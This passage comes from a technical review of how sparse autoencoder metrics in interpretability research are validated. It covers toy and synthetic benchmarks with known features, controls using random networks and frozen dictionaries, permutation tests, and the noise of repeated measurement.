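The previous section's counterexamples show that a panel can mislead, but not how often it does so with trained SAEs. The most direct way to find out is to construct the features, compute the metric without using knowledge of them, and compare the result with the correct answer. When an SAE scores badly on a language model, the problem could be the SAE, the score, or the assumption that the model has such features at all. An experimenter who constructed the features can distinguish these possibilities.

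### Testing ψ on toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested ψ on 100 toy models of the kind Elhage and colleagues invented. Each one compresses 20 features into 5 neurons. The models differ in sparsity, with the probability that a feature is zero ranging from 0.001 to 0.999. The researchers took 10,000 activations from each trained model, trained an SAE with 40 latents on them, and computed ψ from the activity of those latents.

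They then measured superposition directly from the toy model's weight matrix W to get a reference value. They did not use 20 as the reference because a toy model often drops some of its features. The ψ they got through the SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with this reference. The older measure, based on squared weights, worked as well as theirs on the toy model's own weights (0.99 for both), but on the SAE's weights it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 when the correct values were 1 to 4.

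A correlation of 0.94 is good, but because the reference also comes from a formula applied to weights, the test mainly shows that little is lost when an SAE is used in place of the true features. Doubling every ψ would leave r at 0.94, so the experiment doesn't establish that superposition begins at ψ = 1. Within any one toy model, all the features are equally frequent, which makes the latents' shares of activity fairly even. The 100 models therefore include no case like the previous section's counterexample, in which very uneven shares pushed ψ below 1 despite overlap.

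The correlation held up in most of the other settings the researchers tried, but it weakened when the penalty on activity was strong enough to silence latents, when the dictionary had too few latents for the features or so many that features split, and when the toy models were too small or too large to train reliably. Bereska and colleagues attribute these failures to the toy models and the SAEs, not to ψ itself. That is fair, but someone studying a real network can't tell whether their SAE has too many latents or too few.

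### What ψ showed in trained networks

The nearest thing to a second test with a known answer uses Tracr, a compiler that turns short human-written programs into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind language models). Bereska and colleagues took programs that reverse or sort a sequence and compressed the networks' activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The number of effective features, F, settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. As the reversal network shrank from its original 45 dimensions, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1 and stopped there. Further compression lowered F along with the number of dimensions, and eventually the network stopped working. The researchers had hoped to produce high values of ψ, and they suspect that superposition never appeared because these tasks use most of their features on every input. The experiment is indirect evidence that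 F can be a meaningful count of features when the task is this simple.

Bereska and colleagues next applied ψ to networks whose true features are unknown, in experiments they describe as exploratory. One experiment tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't depend on any single one. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because features spread redundantly over several neurons. But in small networks trained to tell whether groups of bits had an odd or even sum, F fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies take up room that other features would have occupied. If so, ψ distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, as a measure of superposition should. However, accuracy also fell, and the networks might have had fewer features simply because they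 had learned less.

F was also measured during grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later suddenly starts to get unseen ones right. In a network learning addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply when this change happened. Across 100 checkpoints, F had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a separate estimate of a model's complexity. The checkpoints all came from a single training run, so they are not independent.

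On Pythia-70M, a small language model, F peaked in an early layer, where about 21,000 latents fired, and then declined. The paper's text gives the number of effective features as 5,600, but a figure caption gives the peak as 10,000, or 20 per neuron. The true count is unknown, so nobody can tell which estimate is closer.

The most surprising result came from adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to fool it. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such attacks because, when features overlap, an attacker can make small changes to several minor features that together interfere with an important one. On that view, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

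Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers of several types and sizes. On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its starting value. With ten classes, F generally fell, by up to 60%. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a deeper network, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the late ones gained up to four times as many. They conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defense, while one without it prunes features.

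Some networks became more robust while their measured superposition, ψ, rose, which contradicts the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. The strength of this evidence depends on whether ψ captures what an attacker exploits, which is overlap between feature directions. The formula for ψ doesn't include directions, so a robust network could have more effective features and still arrange the important ones with less overlap. In three-class tasks, mild adversarial training also raised F while stronger training lowered it, and the researchers have no explanation for that. I think the result refutes the simple prediction that ψ falls as robustness rises, but leaves the role of interference open.

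### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

ψ depends on the SAE having found the features, and people usually judge that by explained variance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether they should. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and called these the features. Each artificial activation is a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the truth.

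The researchers compared four designs. TopK keeps the K most active latents on each input. BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, and Matryoshka makes each nested portion of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on its own. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

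In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more frequent than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The arithmetic of the loss explains why frequent features win. If an SAE leaves out feature i, which is active with probability pᵢ, the average squared error grows by roughly

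pᵢ × (mean squared strength of feature i)

In this experiment, the features' strengths all came from one distribution, so the features differed only in frequency, from about 1 in 16 inputs to about 1 in 300,000. That range implies that the most frequent 9% of features account for nearly 60% of the variance, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss 1,600 rare features with almost no change in its explained variance.

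Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally frequent, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to a language model, and they attribute it to the simplified setting.

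### Nested and correlated features

Real features aren't independent, so *SynthSAEBench* starts by drawing correlated random numbers, one per feature. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold chosen to give it the right frequency. The benchmark then turns off any feature whose parent is inactive, so "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. If two siblings such as "dog" and "bird" both fire, it turns off one at random. The activation is the sum of the remaining features' directions, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 hierarchies.

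The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, on the grounds that a language model also has more features than any SAE has latents. One of the scores is F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88 despite its poor explained variance. Simple classifiers trained on the true feature labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these features, but the SAEs did not fully separate it.

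Matching Pursuit had the best explained variance of the designs but did poorly at finding features. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. When the researchers made the space more crowded by reducing its dimensions, Matching Pursuit reconstructed better while the other designs reconstructed less well, but its match with the true features got worse.

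A rough calculation shows how crowding can help reconstruction. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Using that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. If each later step went equally well, 20 steps would remove over 90%, even though the dictionary is unrelated to the true features. Ordinary SAEs choose all their latents at once, so they can't fit what remains after each step. Interference thus helps a flexible enough SAE reconstruct its input, and a panel would show this as an improvement.

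Correlation has a similar but milder effect. Strengthening it raised the explained variance of most designs and slightly lowered their F1, which fits earlier findings that SAEs merge features that tend to occur together.

### The wrong number of active latents

Before they built SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found a case, reported in *Sparse but Wrong*, where the loss is lower for a wrong dictionary than for the correct one. They used five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a small component of the first feature. When they made the correlations negative,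 the latents took on a negative component instead.

The reason is that an SAE with too low an L0 has to leave something out. If two features often occur together, a latent that includes a little of both will recover some of what the limit excludes. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited two SAEs to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the one built from the true features had 4.88. They also prove that when the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local optimum. People who compare SAE designs in the usual way, by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

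Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. Starting with a low L0 and raising it to the right value during training did not fully repair the damage.

A wrong L0 also distorts the overlap number. The features in these tests were all at right angles, so there was no interference between them. The SAEs' latents nevertheless overlapped when L0 was wrong, and they overlapped least when it was right. Someone who computed mean squared overlap from the decoder would have reported interference that existed only in the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this effect as a diagnostic, looking for the L0 at which overlap is low. In two language models, overlap jumped when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs just above that point were also the best at detecting labelled concepts. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The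 method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one, because overlap can be nearly constant over a wide range of L0.

### Chess and Othello

Earlier work looked for known features in networks that had learned a real task. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list only the moves, but the models predict legal moves so well that they must keep track of the board. Researchers can therefore write down properties that the models ought to represent, such as a white knight on f3. Chess has 768 such properties, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 types of piece.

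The coverage metric finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores of these latents. In the chess model, the best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on a copy of the network with random weights. This is good evidence that the SAEs picked up something the network had learned. Linear probes, which are classifiers trained separately for each property, scored 0.98, which shows that much of the board was easy to read from the activations even though no single latent represented it.

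A second metric, board reconstruction, allows several latents to share a property. It collects every latent for which the property holds at least 95% of the times it fires on 1,000 games, then predicts the property on new games whenever any of them fires. For example, a latent that fires only for a knight on f3 in a common opening would have poor recall and add little to coverage, but it would help to reconstruct the board. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the team's own summary, gives reconstruction scores of 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello.

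The list of properties is the weak point, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects their preconceptions. A probe can decode "knight on f3" from the activations even if the network builds that fact out of other features. A low coverage score might then mean that the SAE found the network's features but the researchers had listed different ones.

Board games also differ from text. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello model uses far more features at once than language models do. In its late layers, the average number of active latents came close to the layer's full width of 128. SAEs assume sparsity, so a poor result on Othello may be weak evidence about how well they work on text.

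### What counts as a match

All of these recovery rates depend on a rule for deciding when a latent matches a feature, and the rules differ. SynthSAEBench's main score for directions is the average cosine over one-to-one pairs of latents and features, chosen to maximize the total cosine. Korznikov and colleagues match each feature to its nearest latent, so two features can share the same latent.

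Suppose that an SAE with 4,096 latents has learned 4,096 of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features perfectly. The one-to-one rule gives it a score of 1, because it averages over only as many pairs as there are latents. If we instead average each feature's cosine with its nearest latent over all features, the score falls to about 0.35, because three quarters of the features are missing. A worse SAE could score higher. If every latent were an equal blend of four features, each feature would have a cosine of about 0.5 with its nearest latent.

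This may help to explain a direct clash. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average nearest cosine:

| Design | Explained variance (L0 = 20) | Average cosine (L0 = 20) | Explained variance (L0 = 100) | Average cosine (L0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
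| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last here, although the benchmark's creators found it the best at recovering features. The two teams must have run somewhat different tests. A dictionary of 4,096 latents can't average 0.825 over all 16,384 features, so Korznikov and colleagues must have used a larger dictionary or counted fewer features. The two teams may also have used different training methods.

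The table also supports explained variance more than the paper's argument suggests. At an L0 of 20, explained variance and feature recovery rank the four designs in the same order, and at an L0 of 100 the rankings differ only in the order of two near-ties. But two rows with an explained variance of about 0.89 have average cosines of 0.49 and 0.64. Explained variance seems able to rank similar SAEs in some settings, but it can fail when the designs differ more, as it does with Matching Pursuit. In both cases, its value does not indicate how many features an SAE has found.

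A latent can match a feature's direction without firing on the same inputs as the feature. *SynthSAEBench* found that, in every design, making the features' strengths more variable improved the latents' directions but lowered their F1. Strong activations made the directions easier to learn, while weak ones became hard to distinguish from interference.

Whether one starts from the features or from the latents also matters. In a master's thesis on a small Othello model, Zhang (2026) looked for a combination of game properties that predicts when each latent fires. The latents came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a layer's computation. In the first layer, 58.1% of latents had a nearly perfect match, with an F1 above 0.99. This figure measures how many latents have an explanation, so it would be the same even if half of the board had no latent.

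### From synthetic data to real networks

SynthSAEBench describes its benchmark as a lower bound. The benchmark's features are directions that add up, exactly as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. This is a strong argument against blaming every failure on that assumption. But the benchmark is a lower bound only if the artificial problem is also easier in other respects, which isn't guaranteed. Overlap between random directions depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. Korznikov and colleagues used a realistic ratio of 32 features per dimension, but in only 100 dimensions, where a feature's nearest neighbor typically has a cosine of about 0.35. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 0.15, which the paper estimates is comparable to a billion features in a language model with around 2,000 dimensions. Some of the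 failures in Korznikov and colleagues' test may come from crowding that real layers don't have.

There is some evidence that the results transfer to language models. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in them, including Matryoshka's good detection with poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit's opposite profile, and the advantage of supervised classifiers. Agreement on these known patterns doesn't validate the benchmark for new ones. It was built without knowing how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, and SynthSAEBench warns that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to simulate. It also omits some known structure, such as features that form circles instead of single directions.

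Synthetic activations also do not feed into later layers of a network, so switching a feature off cannot change any behaviour. *SynthSAEBench* can therefore test whether a metric tracks the recovery of features, but not whether it predicts what a network will do. Benchmark scores that need real text cannot be tested on synthetic activations either, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives this as the reason it could check only some scores against known features.

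## Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

Even when nobody knows the true features, researchers can remove the learned structure, repeat the analysis and compare the new score with the original. This null control serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. If an SAE scores 0.87 on a network that has learned nothing, the same score on a trained network is not evidence of learning.

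Beating a null control shows that a score depends on something learned, but not that the SAE has found the right features. If a score fails to beat the control, the network may still have structure that this score can't detect.

Researchers can test a metric by randomising either the network or the dictionary, and a metric can pass one test but fail the other. Randomising the network's weights removes everything the network learned, but researchers can still train an SAE on its activations in the usual way. This tests whether the score depends on the network's training. To test whether the score depends on what the SAE learned, researchers keep the trained network and fix part of the SAE at random values.

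### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model. The first version was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output.

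To see what complete failure would look like, they also took the trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "cat" had different vectors.

Their main metric was automated interpretability. A language model reads text examples on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which marked tokens in new examples activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

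In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random networks. Loss recovered was not useful here, because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without its activations replaced.

The gap was wider in the smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The chess SAEs described earlier also did far better on a trained network. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts tend to be rare, while useful chess concepts need not be.

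Why would a random network look interpretable? It scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same token in much the same way each time. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few sparse features, x = Dz + noise, where z holds the feature values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The result is still a sum of the same sparse features, with directions WD. An SAE can therefore find latents for individual tokens in an untrained network. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may also make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open whether this effect matters more than the sparsity already in the inputs.

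On this account, the interpretability score is working properly. If a latent in a random network fires on the word "Tuesday", then "fires on the word Tuesday" accurately describes it, but this doesn't show that the network learned anything about Tuesdays.

One measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of the distribution of each latent's activity over tokens. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. But the version with inconsistent tokens had high entropy throughout, so high entropy can also mean that a latent fires on nothing in particular, and it is a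 sign of abstraction only when the latent also has a good description.

Random networks don't defeat every method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a network's own dimensions, without an SAE, and reports these detection scores, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 |

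Of 175 candidate features, none reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, while 11 did in the random version of Mistral. The control used only one random version of each model, but the gaps are large. The paper attributes the random models' better-than-chance results to similarities between token embeddings that persist through the random layers.

### Dictionaries with random parts

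Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE. They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three controls:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent has a fixed random direction. The encoder still learns when the latent should fire.
- In the softly frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.
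- In the frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random projection of the activation. Training sets only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

They compared the SAEs on explained variance and three tests. The automated interpretability test is much like the one above, but the language model judges whole texts instead of marked tokens. For sparse probing, the researchers pick the latent that best distinguishes texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measure how accurately a simple classifier detects the concept from that latent alone. For causal editing, they replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

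The headline scores of the controls are close to those of the full SAEs: 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, no single control achieved all four. The detailed results for one design (BatchTopK, layer 12 of Gemma, L0 of 160) show a more mixed picture:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
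|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The softly frozen decoder does well on reconstruction and editing, and the frozen decoder does well on probing.

An obvious objection is that these controls aren't very random. Shi and colleagues point out that the parts the researchers did not freeze still train on real activations. Even the frozen decoder in the table used random directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, its explained variance fell to 0.43.

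The reply is strongest against the softly frozen decoder. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature, but turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises the cosine to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a softly frozen latent has essentially no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a latent with a cosine of 0.6 can still carry a lot of information about the feature.

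The reason for this control comes from an ordinary training run. The dictionary's reconstructions reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with a final value of 0.86, even though most of the dictionary's directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

### What each score can detect

Explained variance can distinguish a trained dictionary from a frozen one. In all 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs, full SAEs explained statistically significantly more variance than the frozen versions. The frozen decoder in the table leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the full SAE. But explained variance is poor at distinguishing a trained network from a random one, so a value of 0.85 is better evidence that the SAE was trained than that the network learned anything meaningful.

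A random dictionary gets a nearly perfect score on the overlap part of the panel without any learning. Uniformly random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a mean squared overlap of about 0.00043, and the lowest possible value for Gemma's 73,728 latents is about 0.00042.

Neither team computed ψ on its controls. I expect ψ to be unreliable on random networks. If an SAE finds thousands of latents for individual tokens in such a network, and activity is spread fairly evenly across them, ψ could be well above 1 even though the network has learned no features.

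Automated interpretability scores depend mainly on when a latent fires, so they should be more sensitive to the encoder than to the decoder. Consistent with this, the softly frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the full one, whereas only about 30% of latents in the version with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7. A high score is therefore evidence that a latent fires on a describable set of inputs, but only weak evidence that its direction plays a role in the network's computation.

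Sparse probing with one latent barely distinguishes learned directions from random ones. Guessing would be right half the time. The full SAE's accuracy is 0.221 above that, and the frozen decoder's is 0.192 above it, or 87% as much. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. The full SAE was significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons. We can't conclude that the controls were equally good in the other nine, because a real difference can easily go undetected with three training runs per SAE.

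Using five latents instead of one helps somewhat, widening the gap between the full SAE and the best control in five of the six combinations of design and layer. Shi and colleagues interpret this to mean that learned latents work better together, even if they are not much better individually. But for the SAE in the table, the frozen decoder still keeps 85% of the full SAE's lead over guessing, so the raw gap grew mostly because both scores rose.

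Causal editing needs a different baseline because its score averages two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. At the deeper Gemma layer and in Llama, even the full SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen Llama dictionary collapsed, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485. Shi and colleagues therefore treat layer 12 of Gemma as the informative case.

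At that layer, the editing score does improve when directions are learned. With uniformly random, fully frozen directions it was 0.562, only slightly better than doing nothing. When the researchers let directions move but required a cosine of at least 0.95 with their starting points, it rose to 0.681. At most a tenth of each direction's squared length could then come from training, yet that was enough for most of the improvement. This is evidence against the idea that random directions edit as well as learned ones, but it also shows that a good editing score doesn't require directions close to the true features.

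### Editing a known circuit

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used a stricter editing test and got a clearer result. It studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced the components that produce this answer, so the researchers knew where to intervene and knew that the properties that mattered were the two names and their order.

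They took an activation a from one sentence and an activation a′ from a sentence that differed in, say, the order of the names. They then looked for a few latents to remove from a, and a few to add from a′, that would bring it as close as possible to a′:

minimise ‖a − Σᵢ∈R αᵢuᵢ + Σᵢ∈A βᵢuᵢ − a′‖, with at most k latents in R and A together

Here uᵢ is a latent's direction, and αᵢ and βᵢ are its activities in the two sentences. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it would if the researchers had replaced a with a′. For SAEs trained on such sentences, k was 2, 4 or 6.

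Without a cap on k, the number of latents an editor may change, even a dictionary of random directions will work, because its directions can together rebuild the whole activation. Korznikov and colleagues describe no such cap in their editing test, where training determines which latents to transfer. That may be one reason their controls did so well.

With the cap, SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences. This is good evidence that the ordinary SAEs had learned directions useful for this task, and that the test could distinguish them from random directions.

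In the same experiment, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on general text, the kind most people use, performed only about as well as the frozen SAEs. The general-text SAEs often needed 32 or more edits to have a noticeable effect. The comparison is a little unfair, because the frozen SAEs had trained on the task's own sentences. A fairer control would freeze the decoder of an SAE trained on general text. The researchers also did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. Still, if a specialised SAE passes this test, that doesn't show that a general one would.

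### From a control to a hypothesis test

So far, most of these comparisons have used one or a few random versions of the trained system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They tested many locations in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

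The researchers gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations in each layer and looked for directions that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. About five in every hundred unrelated directions will pass by chance, and a standard correction would remove them. But a classifier trained on the random activations also did better than chance at predicting whether a review was positive. This is harder to correct for, because a random network still passes on information about which words are in a review.

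The proposed remedy is to randomise the network B times, run the full analysis each time, and count how many of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random scores ≥ the observed score) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold. It also means p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

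Let's apply this to our hypothetical panel, with its explained variance of 0.85. Suppose that a researcher randomises the network 19 times, trains an SAE on each version, and gets these values:

0.74, 0.75, 0.76, 0.77, 0.77, 0.78, 0.78, 0.79, 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81, 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84, 0.86, 0.87

Two of the random networks score at least 0.85, so p = (1 + 2) / 20 = 0.15. The random networks average 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the trained network's score of 0.85 is only 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. That score is unremarkable compared with those of networks that have learned nothing, even though it is far above 0.

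A low p would not mean that the difference is large. If all 19 random values had been between 0.83 and 0.84, p would be 0.05, the lowest possible with 19 random networks, even though training had added at most 0.02 to the score. The researcher should report the size of the difference along with p.

Testing all three numbers in the panel raises the chance of a false alarm, which is the salmon problem again. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 14%. Dividing the threshold by three fixes this, but then p must be able to fall below 0.0167, which takes at least 59 random networks. The paper argues that such controls take little compute, which is true for simple classifiers, but with SAEs each random network needs its own dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each dictionary, so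 training 59 that way would take about a month.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In predicting the sentiment of film reviews, classifiers trained on each layer of BERT easily beat guessing, but none was distinguishable from classifiers trained on random networks. In predicting parts of speech, only classifiers trained on the middle layers beat those trained on random networks. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it was already present in the token embeddings.

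The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. Here the random versions kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so the later layers had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

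A control that randomises one block of layers tests whether the score depends on that block, and one that uses a partly trained network tests whether it depends on the later stages of training. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations, but these would be useless for our panel because a rotation doesn't change any of its three numbers.

### Four ways to be wrong

The paper distinguishes four failure modes, and null controls don't help equally with all of them.

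Estimation error means the result would change with another random seed, dataset or setting, or that the researchers ran many tests without correcting for the number of tests. Ordinary statistics can deal with this. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. An SAE would have this problem if a layer's activations weren't close to a sparse sum of directions.

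In other cases the claim is about something other than the measured quantity. Someone might show that a concept can be read from a layer and conclude that the network computes it there. The random BERT example combines this mismatch with estimation error. Null controls are most useful in these cases because they show how much of the score would remain without the supposed computation.

The paper describes non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the deepest problem. In its example, a tiny network has two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. Either node alone reproduces the network's behaviour when the other is switched off. The A-only and B-only explanations therefore both fit perfectly, and both would easily beat a random network. To find out that the network uses both nodes, a researcher has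 to force each node on in turn while the input is off, and see that the output comes on both times. Forcing on only A would rule out the B-only explanation but not the A-only one.

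## Repeated measurement: noise, seeds and pipeline choices

Most published SAE scores come from one trained dictionary, evaluated once with one choice of texts and settings. Repeating the work can give a different score for three reasons. Many metrics use randomly chosen texts or latents, so the same SAE can score differently when evaluated again. Training the SAE from a new random starting point produces a different dictionary. And another team may use other texts, or another language model to describe the latents. Averaging over more runs reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove differences in scores caused by different evaluation methods.

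### Five requirements and three tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six of the evaluations in SAEBench. It lists five properties that a good metric of SAE quality should have:

- Where the true quality of an SAE is known, a better SAE gets a higher score.
- The score rises as the SAE trains.
- Evaluating the same SAE with another random seed gives nearly the same score.
- Differences between SAEs are much larger than the random movement of the score from one training checkpoint to the next.
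- The ranking of SAEs does not depend on settings that ought to be interchangeable.

The second requirement is debatable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE with too low an L0 moves away from the correct dictionary during training, so a valid metric should fall in that case. The requirement is reasonable for an SAE that has sensible settings and starts from random directions.

The audit uses three tests because no single set of SAEs is enough to check all five properties. One evaluates a published SAE five times with different seeds. Another compares SAEs' scores at many checkpoints during training. The last uses 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, where the true features are known.

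### Rerunning a metric on the same SAE

Two of the audited metrics measure the effect of switching latents off. For spurious correlation removal, the researcher trains a classifier to detect a profession on examples where, for example, all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman, so the classifier can rely on gender. The researcher then switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to this bias comes back. For targeted probe perturbation, the researcher trains one classifier per profession, switches off the N latents that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'.

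The audit ran each metric five times on an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The relative variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
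| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

On a smaller SAE for the same layer, targeted probe perturbation with N = 5 varied by 42%. Its average score was only 0.022, so small absolute changes were large relative to it. Some of the noise in automated interpretability comes from the random choice of 1,000 latents to describe. Describing the same latents every time cut the variation from 0.5% to 0.2%.

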